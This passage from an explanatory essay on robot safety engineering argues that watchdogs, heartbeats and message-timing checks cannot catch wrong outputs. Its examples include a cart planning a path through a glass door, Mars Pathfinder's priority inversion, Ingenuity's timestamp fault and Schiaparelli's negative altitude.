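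AUTOSAR's *Specification of Health Monitoring* (2024) says that AUTOSAR removed the channels from the specification common to its platforms in 2020. They remained for the larger computers until 2024, though AUTOSAR had declared them obsolete there in 2021. The remaining supervisions check only timing and order. Computers can still pass health information to one another, according to AUTOSAR's *Requirements on Health Monitoring* (2025), but forwarding a status does not make it more accurate.

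Google's version of Android for vehicle computers also produces a regular health report. Android Open Source Project's *Health monitoring* describes two required yes-or-no fields in the report. One shows whether all monitored services are healthy and send their heartbeats on time, and the other shows whether all the services that should be running are alive. A service could be alive and send its heartbeats on time while sending out a wrong map.

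### Deadlines and lifespans for messages

The checks so far only require the planner to reach "publish". If the motor controller runs on another computer, the planned path must also cross a network, which can delay or lose it even when both programs run correctly. ROS 2, the robot communication software, has settings that let the receiving program detect some of these problems.

The deadline setting is the longest acceptable gap between messages on one topic, which is a named channel such as "path". If the motor controller's deadline is 150 ms and no path arrives in that time, ROS 2 raises an event that the controller's program can respond to, for example by braking. The publisher, which sends the paths, has its own deadline setting, and ROS 2 connects the two programs only if the publisher's deadline is no longer than the receiver's. A publisher with a 200 ms deadline would not be connected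 to this controller. If developers set no deadline, ROS 2 usually doesn't check the gap.

A message that arrives within the deadline may still be old. The lifespan setting limits the time between publication and reception. With a lifespan of 200 ms, ROS 2 silently drops a path that spent 400 ms in a queue, so the controller also needs a deadline to react to the missing path.

However, the lifespan starts when the message is published, not when the scanner made its measurement. If a program republishes a ten-second-old scan from memory, ROS 2 treats it as new. A message that satisfies both settings arrived soon enough after the previous message and soon enough after its own publication, but the measurements in it may still be old.

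The third setting, liveliness, has an automatic and a manual version. In the automatic version, a battery report can renew the lease of a silent map publisher. The Object Management Group's *Data Distribution Service* (2015), the standard for the messaging layer beneath most ROS 2 systems, describes an even weaker check, in which the messaging layer renews the lease itself as long as the process exists and the network connection works. A program whose own code has hung can therefore still count as alive.

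In the manual version, the program must publish on the topic or call a function to assert that it is alive. This is better evidence, because the program's own code has to run. But if a developer puts the call in a timer routine, the manual version has the same weakness that Barr criticised in the Camry's watchdog kick.

### Heartbeats on a drone

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, uses heartbeats in a similar way. In its "offboard" mode, a separate computer sends the autopilot a stream of targets, such as positions or speeds. According to PX4's user guide, the autopilot hands over control only after it has received signals for more than a second, and it then requires at least two signals a second. If the stream stops, PX4 takes back control and carries out a preset action, such as holding position or landing. The default timeout is one second, in which a drone flying at 5 m/s covers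 5 m.

If the other computer runs ROS 2, the heartbeat is a short message naming the type of control it wants, such as position or speed. The computer sends the targets in a separate message. If a timer sends the heartbeat while another part of the program calculates the targets, the heartbeat can continue after the calculation stops. The heartbeat shows only that the routine sending it is running and that the link works. Even if PX4 responds correctly to a lost heartbeat, it can still follow a target inside a building as long as the heartbeat continues.

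A drone's radio control link can fail while still appearing to work. When the receiver loses contact with the pilot's transmitter, it may output nothing, output a preset throttle value, or repeat the last stick positions, depending on the model. The PX4 autopilot detects missing output automatically and can recognise the preset value if the owner configures it to. According to the PX4 guide, it cannot detect repeated stick positions, because they look like valid input. If the pilot was flying forward when contact was lost, the autopilot keeps receiving the forward command on time.

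### Counters and checksums

Networks can also damage, repeat or reorder messages. In AUTOSAR's end-to-end protection, the sender adds information that the receiver checks for these faults. One common format, Profile 4, adds 12 bytes to a message. Two bytes give the message's length, two contain a counter that rises by one with each message, and four identify the kind of message. The other four hold a checksum, a number the sender calculates from the rest of the message.

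The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if its result differs from the checksum. A randomly garbled message has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing. The identifier stops a battery report from getting through as a motor order, and the counter shows whether a message is the next in line. The receiver also notes how long it has gone without a valid new message. For the cart's motor controller, the checks could turn out as follows:

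| What arrives from the planner | Result |
|---|---|
| Counters 17, 18, 20 | One message is missing. The receiver accepts number 20 if its settings allow a gap |
| Counters 18, 18, 18 | A repeated message, perhaps from a faulty network device |
| Counter 19, with a checksum that does not match | Damage on the way. The receiver rejects the message |
| Nothing for 300 ms | Timeout |
| Counters 18, 19, 20, each with an order to drive at 2 m/s towards the glass door | Valid |

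Together, the checks are good evidence that a message came from the expected sender, that the network left it intact, and that it arrived in order and in time. They protect only against accidental errors, because the checksum involves no secret and an attacker could calculate it too. They cover a message only from the point where the sender adds the counter and the checksum, so a command that was already wrong still gets a correct checksum.

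Whether the receiver can use the counter to detect an old path therefore depends on which part of the sender adds it. If the planner adds the counter when it finishes a path, and another routine then keeps sending that path, the counter stays the same and the receiver can reject the repeats. If the sending routine adds the counter, each copy of the old path gets a new number, and the receiver can't identify the repeats from the counter.

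### Mars Pathfinder's missed deadline

In July 1997, soon after NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed, its computer began resetting. A deadline check had exposed a fault that engineers had failed to track down on Earth. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, explained the cause in *What Really Happened on Mars?* (1997).

The lander's computer exchanged data with its instruments over a shared bus every 125 ms. One task, the scheduler, set up the transfers for the next cycle. Another, the distributor, passed the incoming data to the programs that needed them. The distributor had to finish before the scheduler started again. When the scheduler detected that the distributor had not finished, the software declared an error and reset the computer.

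The distributor had a high priority, so it should have had no trouble getting time on the processor. Reeves traced the delay to this sequence:

1. A low-priority task that handled weather data locked a list that the operating system used for passing data between tasks.
2. Before it could release the lock, several medium-priority tasks interrupted it.
3. The distributor needed the same lock to pass on new weather data, so it had to wait.
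4. The medium-priority tasks went on running, which kept the weather task from resuming and releasing the lock. The distributor was still waiting when the scheduler started.

Engineers call this priority inversion, because an urgent task waits for less urgent ones. In Reeves's account, the scheduler task made the check that led to the resets, so the check was closer to AUTOSAR's deadline supervision than to the watchdog timer described in many retellings.

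The alarm correctly identified the late task but not the cause of the delay. The reset did not fix that cause, so the problem came back. Each reset preserved the data already collected but ended the activities planned for that day. To find the cause, Reeves's team ran the software with detailed logging on a copy of the lander's computer on Earth and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. They then sent the lander a change that turned on priority inheritance, which temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The weather task could then finish quickly and release the list.

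Reeves says the team had seen the problem before the landing but could not reproduce it. Their tests had also not gone far enough. On Mars, data rates were higher than they had expected and the lander did more scientific work, which made the sequence of events behind the problem more likely. The deadline check was triggered by the distributor being late, whether or not anyone had foreseen that sequence.

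### Ingenuity's wrong timestamps

On its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, NASA's small Mars helicopter Ingenuity had a fault in which almost everything stayed on schedule. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, described the flight in *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* (2021).

The helicopter estimated its motion with an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Small errors in such an estimate add up over time, so a camera pointing at the ground took about 30 pictures a second to correct them. The navigation software read each picture's timestamp to find when it was taken, and predicted where rocks and other features should appear at that moment. It then used the difference between their predicted and actual positions in the picture to correct its estimates of the helicopter's position, speed and tilt.

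About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch caused one picture to be lost in delivery, and every later picture arrived with the wrong timestamp. The software compared each picture with a prediction for the wrong moment, found differences that did not exist in reality, and corrected the estimates to remove them. The helicopter began to speed up, slow down and tilt back and forth, at times by more than 20 degrees.

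Ingenuity took 30 pictures a second, or one every 33 ms, and was flying at 4 m/s on the first leg. A timestamp that was wrong by one picture would therefore put the ground about 13 cm from where the software expected it. Tilting increases the error, because even a small rotation within 33 ms shifts the whole picture.

The checks described for the cart would have helped little here. An alive counter set for 30 pictures a second, with a tolerance of one, would have accepted the 29 pictures in the second when one was lost. A 50 ms deadline would have detected the gap of about 67 ms, and a message counter would have shown the missing number. But each would have raised only one alarm, about a single lost picture, which a navigation system can normally do without. The pictures arrived on time and in order for the rest of the flight, so the checks would have raised no further alarms while the helicopter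 swung about.

The error was an incorrect timestamp in the message's contents. To detect it, a monitor would have had to compare the timestamp with another value, such as the message's arrival time minus the camera's usual delay.

Ingenuity had a watchdog timer, which ended a high-speed rotor test on 9 April 2021, before the first flight, when the computer failed to switch into flight mode in time. No timeout ended the sixth flight, and the helicopter landed about five metres from its target. Grip credits the safe landing partly to the wide margin for errors, including timing errors, that the designers had built into the flight controls, and partly to a decision to ignore the camera during the last part of every descent. Once the software stopped using the pictures, Ingenuity stopped swinging, levelled out and touched down normally.

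## Why a timing monitor cannot recognise a wrong answer

The stub planner passed all three of AUTOSAR's supervisions because it imitated the real planner's timing. Any timing monitor would have the same difficulty telling the two planners apart.

### The proof

A timing monitor receives a list such as "read at 0 ms, plan at 30 ms, publish at 60 ms". This list is the trace of a run, written T(r) for run r. The monitor's verdict depends only on the trace, so we can write it as M(T(r)), which is either "alarm" or "no alarm".

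Now take a safe run s and an unsafe run u that have the same trace.

1. By assumption, T(s) = T(u).
2. A function gives the same result for the same input, so M(T(s)) = M(T(u)).
3. If that result is "alarm", the monitor stops a cart that was in no danger. If it is "no alarm", the monitor lets the unsafe run continue. It is wrong about one of the two runs either way.

The proof applies however M works, whether engineers set its thresholds by hand or train it on millions of traces. Adding randomness doesn't help either. If the monitor raises an alarm with probability p for this trace, it stops both the unsafe run and the safe one with probability p.

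In the example of the cart and the glass door, such a pair consists of run s, in which the door is open, and run u, in which it is closed. The laser light passes through the glass, so in both runs the scanner delivers the same distances, the planner does the same calculations, and the checkpoints come at the same times. Those times may vary by a fraction of a millisecond, but they vary in the same way whether the door is open or closed. The traces need to match only until half a second before the impact, because braking any later would not prevent it.

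Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, prove a theorem of the same form about networks of computers. In their example, two computers each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and sends the sum to a fourth. If the fourth receives 23, at least one of the other three must be faulty, though the fourth can't determine which. But if both numbers are 5 and the third computer wrongly sends 12, the fourth can't detect the fault, because 12 would be the correct sum if the numbers were 5 and 7.

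A fault of this sort is non-observable, meaning that everything the observers receive also fits a run in which every computer works correctly. For any such fault, Haeberlen and Kuznetsov construct a good run and a bad run that look identical to the observers. To detect the fault, the observers would have to accuse a computer in the bad run and none in the good run based on the same information, which is impossible. These observers can read the messages, whereas a timing monitor would register only that a number had arrived, so it could not reject even the 23.

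### Crashed, mute and wrong

Network researchers have also worked out how much a failure detector needs to know about the programs it monitors. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) deals with crashes, in which a program works correctly until it stops for good. In the detector it outlines, each program q regularly sends the message "q-is-alive". If another program p doesn't receive the message before a timeout, p adds q to a list of suspects. If the message arrives later, p removes q from the list and lengthens the timeout for q.

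On a network with no limit on delays, one program can never be certain whether another has crashed or is only slow. Chandra and Toueg showed that the programs can still agree on a decision if most of them keep working and their failure detector's mistakes stay within certain bounds. If the mistakes exceed those bounds, the programs may never decide, but they will not reach conflicting decisions.

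The cart has no such protection, since a missed hang can end in a collision. It also cannot keep lengthening its timeout. If the timeout started at 300 ms and doubled after every false alarm, the third false alarm would raise it to 2.4 s, above the 1.5 s limit for a wall 4 m away.

A "q-is-alive" message contains nothing about the work process q does, so the same detector works for any application. But a faulty program may keep sending these messages on time while doing none of its work. Doudou, Garbinato and Guerraoui (2005) point out in *Tolerating Arbitrary Failures With State Machine Replication* that even a perfect crash detector would have no reason to suspect such a program.

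Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues (1999) had defined this condition as muteness, in which a program stops sending the messages that its task requires. The detector in the 2005 chapter uses no heartbeats and works like this:

1. At the start of each round of a joint calculation, the application gives the detector a list of the programs that are due to send something.
2. Whenever the application receives a message that belongs to the calculation, it informs the detector that the sender is not mute.
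3. If the timeout passes without such a report about a program on the list, the detector marks that program as a suspect.

On the cart, a detector like this would count paths and ignore battery reports. Designing it requires knowing which of the application's messages belong to the work and when they are due. The method also fails for programs that are supposed to stop sending messages at some point, because the detector cannot distinguish correct silence from muteness.

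The muteness detector of Doudou and colleagues checks a message's syntax but not its truth, so a false message with correct syntax clears its sender of suspicion just as a true one would. They leave invalid and contradictory messages to the application. *Encapsulating Failure Detection* (2002) argues that detecting arbitrary failures cannot be separated from the application as completely as detecting crashes can. Behaviour is wrong only relative to a specified task, because a program that correctly follows one algorithm can look faulty to a group that correctly follows another.

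Once a detector can read messages and has that specification, wrong messages can be easier to expose than missing ones. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov show that in a network of at least four computers, with at most one faulty, exposing forbidden messages takes up to three messages for each message of the original program. Exposing missing messages takes up to seven, because on a network with unlimited delays a missing message may still arrive. If engineers know the longest possible delay, as the cart's watchdog requires, a detector can determine in finite time whether a message is missing.

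None of this would stop the cart at the glass door. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov define a computer as correct if its outputs follow from its inputs according to its algorithm. The cart's planner meets that definition when it plans a path through a doorway that its map marks as clear, so even a detector that caught every departure from the algorithm would report nothing.

### Wrong answers that take longer

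The proof covers wrong answers with timing that a right answer could also have, but some wrong answers change the timing. Many planners start with a rough path and improve it step by step until further steps barely change it. Suppose each step takes 1 ms and the cart's planner usually needs 40 steps. If there is no safe path, the planner may never settle on one. It then runs to its limit of, say, 90 steps and sends whatever path it has. The 80 ms deadline from the previous section would catch this 90 ms run.

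However, slowness is an unreliable sign of a wrong path. A crowded loading bay slows the planner even when its path is good. An obstacle missing from the world model makes the planner's problem easier, so a dangerous path may take less time to compute than a safe one. In front of the glass door, the world model shows a clear corridor, so the planner finishes quickly.

False alarms are a problem too, because the planner runs 36,000 times an hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that one run in 100,000 produces a dangerous path, and that 30 per cent of dangerous runs and 1 per cent of good runs miss the deadline. In 100,000 runs, the monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms and catch 0.3 dangerous runs on average. Only about one alarm in 3,300 would be genuine, and the cart would stop unnecessarily about 360 times an hour.

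Running time is often even less informative for neural networks. A typical image-recognition network does the same arithmetic for every picture. If one of its layers multiplies 1,000 inputs by a 1,000 × 1,000 grid of weights, that takes a million multiplications whether the picture shows an empty corridor or a child. Its running time is therefore nearly constant. Some networks vary more, for example because they produce their output piece by piece. A later program that sorts the detected objects may also take longer when there are more of them. If the network overlooked the child, that program would finish slightly sooner, just as it would if the child were not there.

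### Test inputs with known answers

A watchdog could instead send the planner a stored scan that shows a wall one metre ahead, and accept the kick only if the planner returns "brake". This is a challenge-response watchdog that tests the planner's actual work rather than a few bits in a register. It would catch the stub, which returns "straight ahead, clear" for every input. It could also catch a damaged memory cell that changes the planner's results without slowing it down.

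The watchdog now checks the content of an answer, so it is no longer a pure timing monitor. If the planner needs 80 ms of each 100 ms cycle, a second run does not fit, so the test has to replace a real planning run. During that cycle, the cart travels another 20 cm on its old path.

A correct answer shows that the planner's computation is intact, at least for that scan, but not that the planner is right about the corridor ahead. At the glass door, the planner passes the test because its computation is intact, and then drives on.

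Adding a stored scan of a closed glass door wouldn't help, because it would be the same as a scan of an open doorway. A planner that braked for it would also brake at every open doorway. As with identical traces, only a measurement that differs between the two cases could distinguish them.

### Kicks that depend on a plausibility test

The cart's builders could also have the planner kick the watchdog only after its path passes a plausibility test, such as whether the cart can stop within the free space ahead. If the path failed the test, the planner would not kick the watchdog, so the cart would brake.

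This can work well, but the test detects wrong paths and the watchdog only applies the brakes. If the builders swapped the test for one that every path passes, the watchdog would still catch the same hangs but no wrong paths. With a small change, the proof covers this design too. The watchdog must give the same verdict to any two runs with the same timing and test results.

The path through the glass door passes the test because the world model marks the doorway as free space. A test that used an ultrasonic sensor might reject the path, since sound pulses bounce off glass.

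Sending the test result through the watchdog means the cart also brakes if the test itself hangs, but it delays braking when a path fails the test. Suppose the planner kicks the watchdog at 0 ms and its next path fails the test at 100 ms. The watchdog doesn't apply the brakes until 300 ms, and the cart travels 0.4 m in those 200 ms. A checker that could block a path directly could act at 100 ms.

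### What better timing coverage can achieve

Some invented figures show how much a better watchdog is worth when content failures also occur. Suppose the cart's software has 10⁻⁴ dangerous timing failures an hour, or 100 in a million hours, and 10⁻⁵ hazardous content failures an hour, or 10 in a million hours. If the watchdog catches a share c of the timing failures and none of the content failures, the rate of failures that remain is

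(1 − c) × 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Unlike the diagnostic coverage in the safety standards, c here includes timing failures caused by software bugs. The calculation also assumes that the brakes always work in time.

| Timing failures caught | Timing failures missed, per million hours | Content failures, per million hours | Total rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
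| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The watchdog is worth having, because even the 90 per cent version removes 90 of the 110 failures. Raising its coverage to 99 per cent removes nine more, and perfecting it removes one more. Combining the 99 per cent watchdog with a content check that caught only half of the content failures would leave six failures in a million hours, compared with ten for a perfect watchdog alone.

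The better watchdog could be the right investment if content failures were a hundred times rarer, because going from 90 to 99 per cent timing coverage would then cut the total from 10.1 failures to 1.1. The builders therefore need to know the rates of both timing and content failures, and the content rate is harder to measure. They can test the watchdog by causing hangs on a workbench, but the rate of content failures depends on where the cart drives and how many glass doors it meets.

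### Copies of the same planner

Engineers often guard against hardware faults by running two copies of a program on separate processors and stopping the machine if their outputs differ. This catches some wrong outputs that a timing monitor misses. If a flipped bit in one processor changes a speed command from 0.2 m/s to 2 m/s, the other copy still commands 0.2 m/s, and the mismatch stops the machine.

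At the glass door, both copies receive the same scan, run the same program and command the same speed, 2 m/s. A third copy with a majority vote would add another vote for the wrong path. A design flaw affects identical programs with identical inputs in the same way, so if each copy misjudges one scene in 10,000, both are wrong in one scene in 10,000. The rate would fall to one in 100 million only if their mistakes were independent.

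*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) discusses duplication in automated cars. A second copy of the main driving function may keep the car running when the first fails, but it doesn't establish that the function is safe, and a common cause may disable both copies. Developers can build the two versions differently, but then they have to decide which one the car should follow when the versions disagree. The paper also mentions that DO-178B, a guideline for aircraft software, discourages using independently written versions as the main route to reliability because the benefit is so hard to quantify.

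Two planners written by separate teams would both plan a path through the glass if they relied on the same laser scanner, so different software alone would not be enough for the cart.

### How the standards divide the problem

Törngren and colleagues distinguish four sources of dangerous situations in automated driving:

- random hardware faults, such as a flipped bit;
- systematic faults, such as a programming mistake;
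- performance limitations, such as a sensor's inability to detect certain objects;
- operational situations, such as a careless driver in another car.

ISO 26262 covers random hardware faults and systematic faults, because it defines a hazard as a possible source of harm caused by a malfunction. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers performance limitations. It deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from a function that works as built but is not good enough for the situation.

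This division does not match the one between timing failures and content failures. Both standards apply to road vehicles, but the cart's failures can be sorted in the same way:

| What happens on the cart | Source | Standard for a similar case in a car | Can a timing monitor detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flipped bit makes the planner hang | Random hardware fault | ISO 26262 | Yes |
| A programming mistake makes the planner hang | Systematic fault | ISO 26262 | Yes |
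| A flipped bit changes 0.2 m/s to 2 m/s | Random hardware fault | ISO 26262 | No |
| A developer leaves the stub in a release | Systematic fault | ISO 26262 | No |
| Laser light passes through a closed glass door | Performance limitation | ISO 21448 | No |

A watchdog therefore covers only part of what ISO 26262 requires, and it contributes nothing towards the glass door.

Machine learning makes the boundary between the standards less clear. If a neural network misses a pedestrian, developers may find no faulty line of code, and they could classify the miss as either a systematic fault or a performance limitation. ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's December 2024 specification for AI components in road vehicles, covers hardware faults, systematic faults and inadequate outputs together. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, is also due for revision. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*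 (2024), a post from a safety certification company, named AI as one of the topics for the third edition, which UL did not expect before 2027.

Performance limitations cause harm only in particular situations, and Törngren and colleagues note that some will always remain. ISO 21448 therefore directs developers to search for situations in which a function is inadequate. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and aims to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and discover as many unknown ones as possible. If nobody on the cart's team has thought about glass, the closed glass door is an unknown hazardous scenario. Once a tester has tried one, the builders can add an ultrasonic sensor or keep the cart out of corridors with glass doors.

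## How a robot comes to see a free path that is not there

The planner steers the cart towards the glass door because the world model marks the doorway as free space. Software can make this kind of error while running exactly on schedule. Mapping software may record an obstacle as empty space, the software that estimates the machine's position and motion may get the position wrong, and a neural-network planner may produce a route or movement that nothing in the camera image supports.

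### The occupancy grid

Many robots store a map of their surroundings as an occupancy grid, a method that Moravec and Elfes introduced in 1985. The grid divides space into cells and gives each cell a probability p of being occupied. *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) describes an open-source version for three-dimensional maps.

The input is a set of laser distances. For each ray, the software records a "hit" in the cell where the ray ended and a "miss" in every cell it crossed on the way. It stores each cell's probability as log-odds,

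L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

so a cell about which nothing is known has p = 0.5 and L = 0, and a negative value means that the cell is probably free. Each new measurement then needs only one addition per cell:

L(new) = L(old) + ln(q / (1 − q)).

Here q is the probability that the cell is occupied, given only the new measurement. MRPT, a software library for mobile robots, sets q to 0.7 for a hit and 0.4 for a miss by default. A hit therefore adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.847, and a miss adds ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.405.

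To plan a path, the software compares each cell's probability with a threshold, say 0.5, and treats the cells below it as free.

### The glass door, ray by ray

Suppose the cart first scans the doorway from 4 m away, and one ray in each scan crosses the same cell in the plane of the closed door. The ray passes through the glass and ends on the shelves behind it, so the cell where it ends gets a hit and the cell that contains the glass gets a miss.

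Hornung and colleagues also describe a limit on the log-odds, which keeps the map from becoming too certain to change. MRPT's default lower limit is −2, or a probability of about 0.12. The table shows the cell with and without this limit as the cart approaches at 2 m/s, scanning ten times a second.

| Rays through the cell | Distance to the door | Log-odds, no limit | Probability, no limit | Probability, with limit |
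|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4.0 m | −0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 3.2 m | −2.03 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2.2 m | −4.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 1.0 m | −6.49 | 0.002 | 0.12 |

At 1 m, the last point where the cart can brake in time, the map without a limit gives the cell about a 1 in 650 chance of containing an obstacle. The limit makes this estimate less extreme but doesn't change the path, because the cell has counted as free since the first ray.

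The timing looks normal because the software does the same additions whether a ray crosses air or glass. When rays cross glass, each on-time update makes the map less accurate.

Adding up log-odds makes sense when the errors in different measurements are independent. If a speck of dust disturbs one ray, the next nine will probably be right and outweigh it. At the glass door, all ten rays are wrong for the same reason, but the software counts them as independent evidence.

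The value of −0.405 is also far too large for glass. If a closed glass door let 95 of every 100 pulses through and an open doorway let all of them through, a miss should add only ln(0.95/1), or about −0.05. Ten misses would then lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.37. Even 0.37 would be too low, because a pane that lets one pulse through will probably also let through the next pulse from almost the same angle.

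### How often robots miss glass

Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues (2024) note in *TOPGN* that glass lets more than 90 per cent of light through and reflects most strongly where a ray meets the surface head-on. A cart approaching a glass door might therefore record hits at one spot and misses on either side. On its map, the door would look like a thin post in an open doorway, and the planner might steer around the post and into the glass.

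Weerakoon and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot in five settings with transparent obstacles, including a glass door, a curved acrylic wall and sheets of clear PVC. They ran ten trials in each setting, and a trial succeeded if the robot reached its goal without hitting anything or stopping for good. A standard planner that used flat laser scans succeeded in 2 of 50 trials. Their method detects the bright spot, draws a line through it at right angles to the ray, and treats everything behind the line as blocked. It succeeded in 41 of 50.

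The researchers chose these settings because they were difficult, so a robot in an ordinary building would fail less often than 48 times in 50. But the trials show that the error in the table happens on real robots, and in three of the five settings the standard planner led to a collision every time.

A camera can help detect glass, because door frames and reflections are often visible in a picture. In *GlassGuard*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) combine a neural network that finds glass in pictures with laser measurements of the frames around it. They tested this on recordings of a robot covering 2.1 km across nine real scenes. With a panoramic camera, the map contained 89 per cent of the glass within 2 m of the robot when measured in cubes 1 m wide, and 81 per cent when measured in cubes 0.5 m wide.

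A map can also mark free space as blocked. One competing method marked 98 per cent of the nearby glass, but it also marked an average of 290 empty cubes as occupied at any moment, compared with 15 for the method of Guo and colleagues. In their examples, planned paths disappear or get much shorter when a map contains this many false obstacles. Stopping for false obstacles is safer than driving into real glass, but it may tempt the robot's owners to switch the detector off.

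The new method takes about 0.73 s per picture on a laptop. In that time the cart would travel almost 1.5 m, more than the 1 m it needs to brake. The software would therefore have to find the door well in advance, but it had marked only 71 per cent of the glass by the time the robot was 5 m away.

### Drop-offs and outdated maps

A flight of stairs leading down can also appear as a free path on the cart's map, even without any glass. If the scanner sweeps horizontally 20 cm above the floor, its rays pass over the steps and hit the far wall. Each scan records a miss for every cell above the stairs, so these cells end up with the same low occupancy probability as the cells in the doorway.

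In this case, the map is correct, because the space above the stairs is empty. The mistake is in the planner's rule that the cart can drive wherever the space is empty, since wheels also need a floor. A more precise scanner would still find empty space there, so the cart needs a sensor that points downwards.

A map can also be out of date. Hornung and colleagues point out that if the sensor has measured a cell as free k times, it must measure the cell as occupied at least k times before the map marks it occupied, assuming that both kinds of measurement carry equal weight. Suppose the cart has scanned an empty spot in the corridor 1,000 times and someone then leaves a pallet there. At ten scans a second, the map would take at least 100 s to change, and the cart would reach the pallet long before that.

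The limit on log-odds solves this problem for obstacles the scanner can detect, such as a pallet. With MRPT's default values, a cell at −2 needs only three hits to rise above zero, which takes 0.3 s, or 0.6 m of travel. But if the builders mapped the warehouse while the glass door was open, no later scan would correct the map after the door was closed, because the scanner can't detect the glass.

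Reading an old map takes the same time as reading a new one, and if a program republishes the old map, ROS 2 treats it as new.

A bad map does the most damage when no later module checks it. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) describes a collision of this kind in tests of robots that follow written directions. The mapping software had classified obstacles as ground the robot could cross. The module that picked the robot's next target could not reject an unsafe one, so it sent the robot into the obstacles.

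### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Even with a perfect map, a robot needs to know where it is and which way it is facing. If the cart estimated its position 50 cm too far to the left, it could steer for an open doorway and hit the door frame. The software that makes such estimates combines data from several sensors, and an error in one can spoil correct data from another.

This destroyed Schiaparelli, a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *EXOMARS 2016*, reports the findings of the inquiry board that he chaired as ESA's inspector general. The lander sensed its rotation with an inertial measurement unit and measured the distance to the ground with a radar. On 19 October 2016, the descent went wrong as follows:

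1. At 14:45:23 UTC, the lander released its parachute. As the parachute filled, the lander swung so fast that its rotation exceeded the maximum the inertial unit could measure. The unit set a flag to indicate this.
2. While the flag was set, the navigation software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum rate. In reality it was swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation ended up wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.
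3. At 14:46:19, the radar came on and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this distance r into a height h, the software used the estimated tilt θ in h = r cos θ. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so a distance of 4 km would become a height of −3.9 km.
4. The software compared the radar data with the inertial data and found that they disagreed. After five seconds it used the radar data anyway, still combined with the wrong tilt, because the lander could not land without the radar.
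5. The calculated height was now below the limit for dropping the parachute, so the lander dropped it. The thrusters fired for three seconds and shut down, with the lander still about 3.7 km up. It hit the ground about 34 seconds later at roughly 150 m/s.

According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds. The software turned them off when the lander's energy, calculated from height and speed, fell below a threshold. On Mars, a height of −3.6 km contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram. Even at the final impact speed of 150 m/s, kinetic energy would have added only about 11,000 joules per kilogram, leaving the total negative.

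A watchdog would not have detected a fault in these steps, because the programs ran and the commands followed from the calculated height. ESA's software specialists concluded that the software had performed as expected. It even reproduced a sign error from its specification, though later tests showed that the error was harmless.

Timing the saturation flag would have been useful, though. The engineers expected it to stay set for 15 ms, but according to an ESA statement quoted by Lakdawalla (2016), the saturation lasted about one second. If a 165-degree error built up over that second, 15 ms would have produced only about 2.5 degrees. A monitor that raised an alarm when the flag stayed set for more than, for example, 50 ms could have caught the fault before the radar came on. But someone would have had to think of monitoring the flag, and the designers had not considered saturation a danger.

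The lander also had a content check that compared radar and inertial data. It detected the disagreement, but a timeout then overrode the check. The designers had assumed that any disagreement would come from the radar, so the software did not check the estimated tilt. It also had no rule that a lander hanging from a parachute cannot be below ground.

The board was less certain why the lander had swung so violently. It concluded that the parachute repeatedly expanding and contracting could explain the motion by itself, but it also listed wind, uneven inflation and movement of the parachute in the lander's wake as contributors. Tolker-Nielsen writes that a 15 ms flag would "probably" have led to a successful landing, so the link between the flag and the crash is also partly a judgement.

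### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity took good pictures on its sixth flight, but they had wrong timestamps. On its last flight, on 18 January 2024, the pictures contained too little information.

Ingenuity's navigation software needed features such as pebbles to track from one picture to the next, and it was designed for flat, pebbly ground. By its 72nd flight, the helicopter had reached an area of steep sand ripples with few visible features. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that it climbed to 12 m, hovered, and began to descend 19 seconds after take-off. About a second later, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating.

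Without features, the software has to rely more on the inertial unit, and small errors grow. As an illustration, if its estimate of the helicopter's tilt were wrong by one degree, it would mistake about 0.065 m/s² of Mars's gravity for sideways acceleration. After 12 seconds, that alone would make the estimated speed wrong by almost 0.8 m/s. JPL reports that photographs taken after the flight indicate that navigation errors caused high sideways speed at touchdown, but it does not give the speed.

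A camera photographs smooth sand as quickly as pebbles, so a monitor that counted pictures would not raise an alarm. The number of features in each picture would be a better warning sign, but a monitor has to analyze the content of the pictures to use it. A helicopter in the air also can't respond to an alarm by switching off its motors.

In the most likely scenario, Ingenuity hit the slope of a ripple, tipped suddenly and overloaded its blades. All four blades snapped. The investigators had no flight recorder or witnesses, and Grip, the helicopter's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the available data. SpaceNews quotes him as saying the root cause was poor navigation over bland terrain, "possibly in combination with high local slopes". The investigators are therefore fairly confident that the lack of features contributed to the crash, but less sure how much the slope did.

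### From pictures to movements

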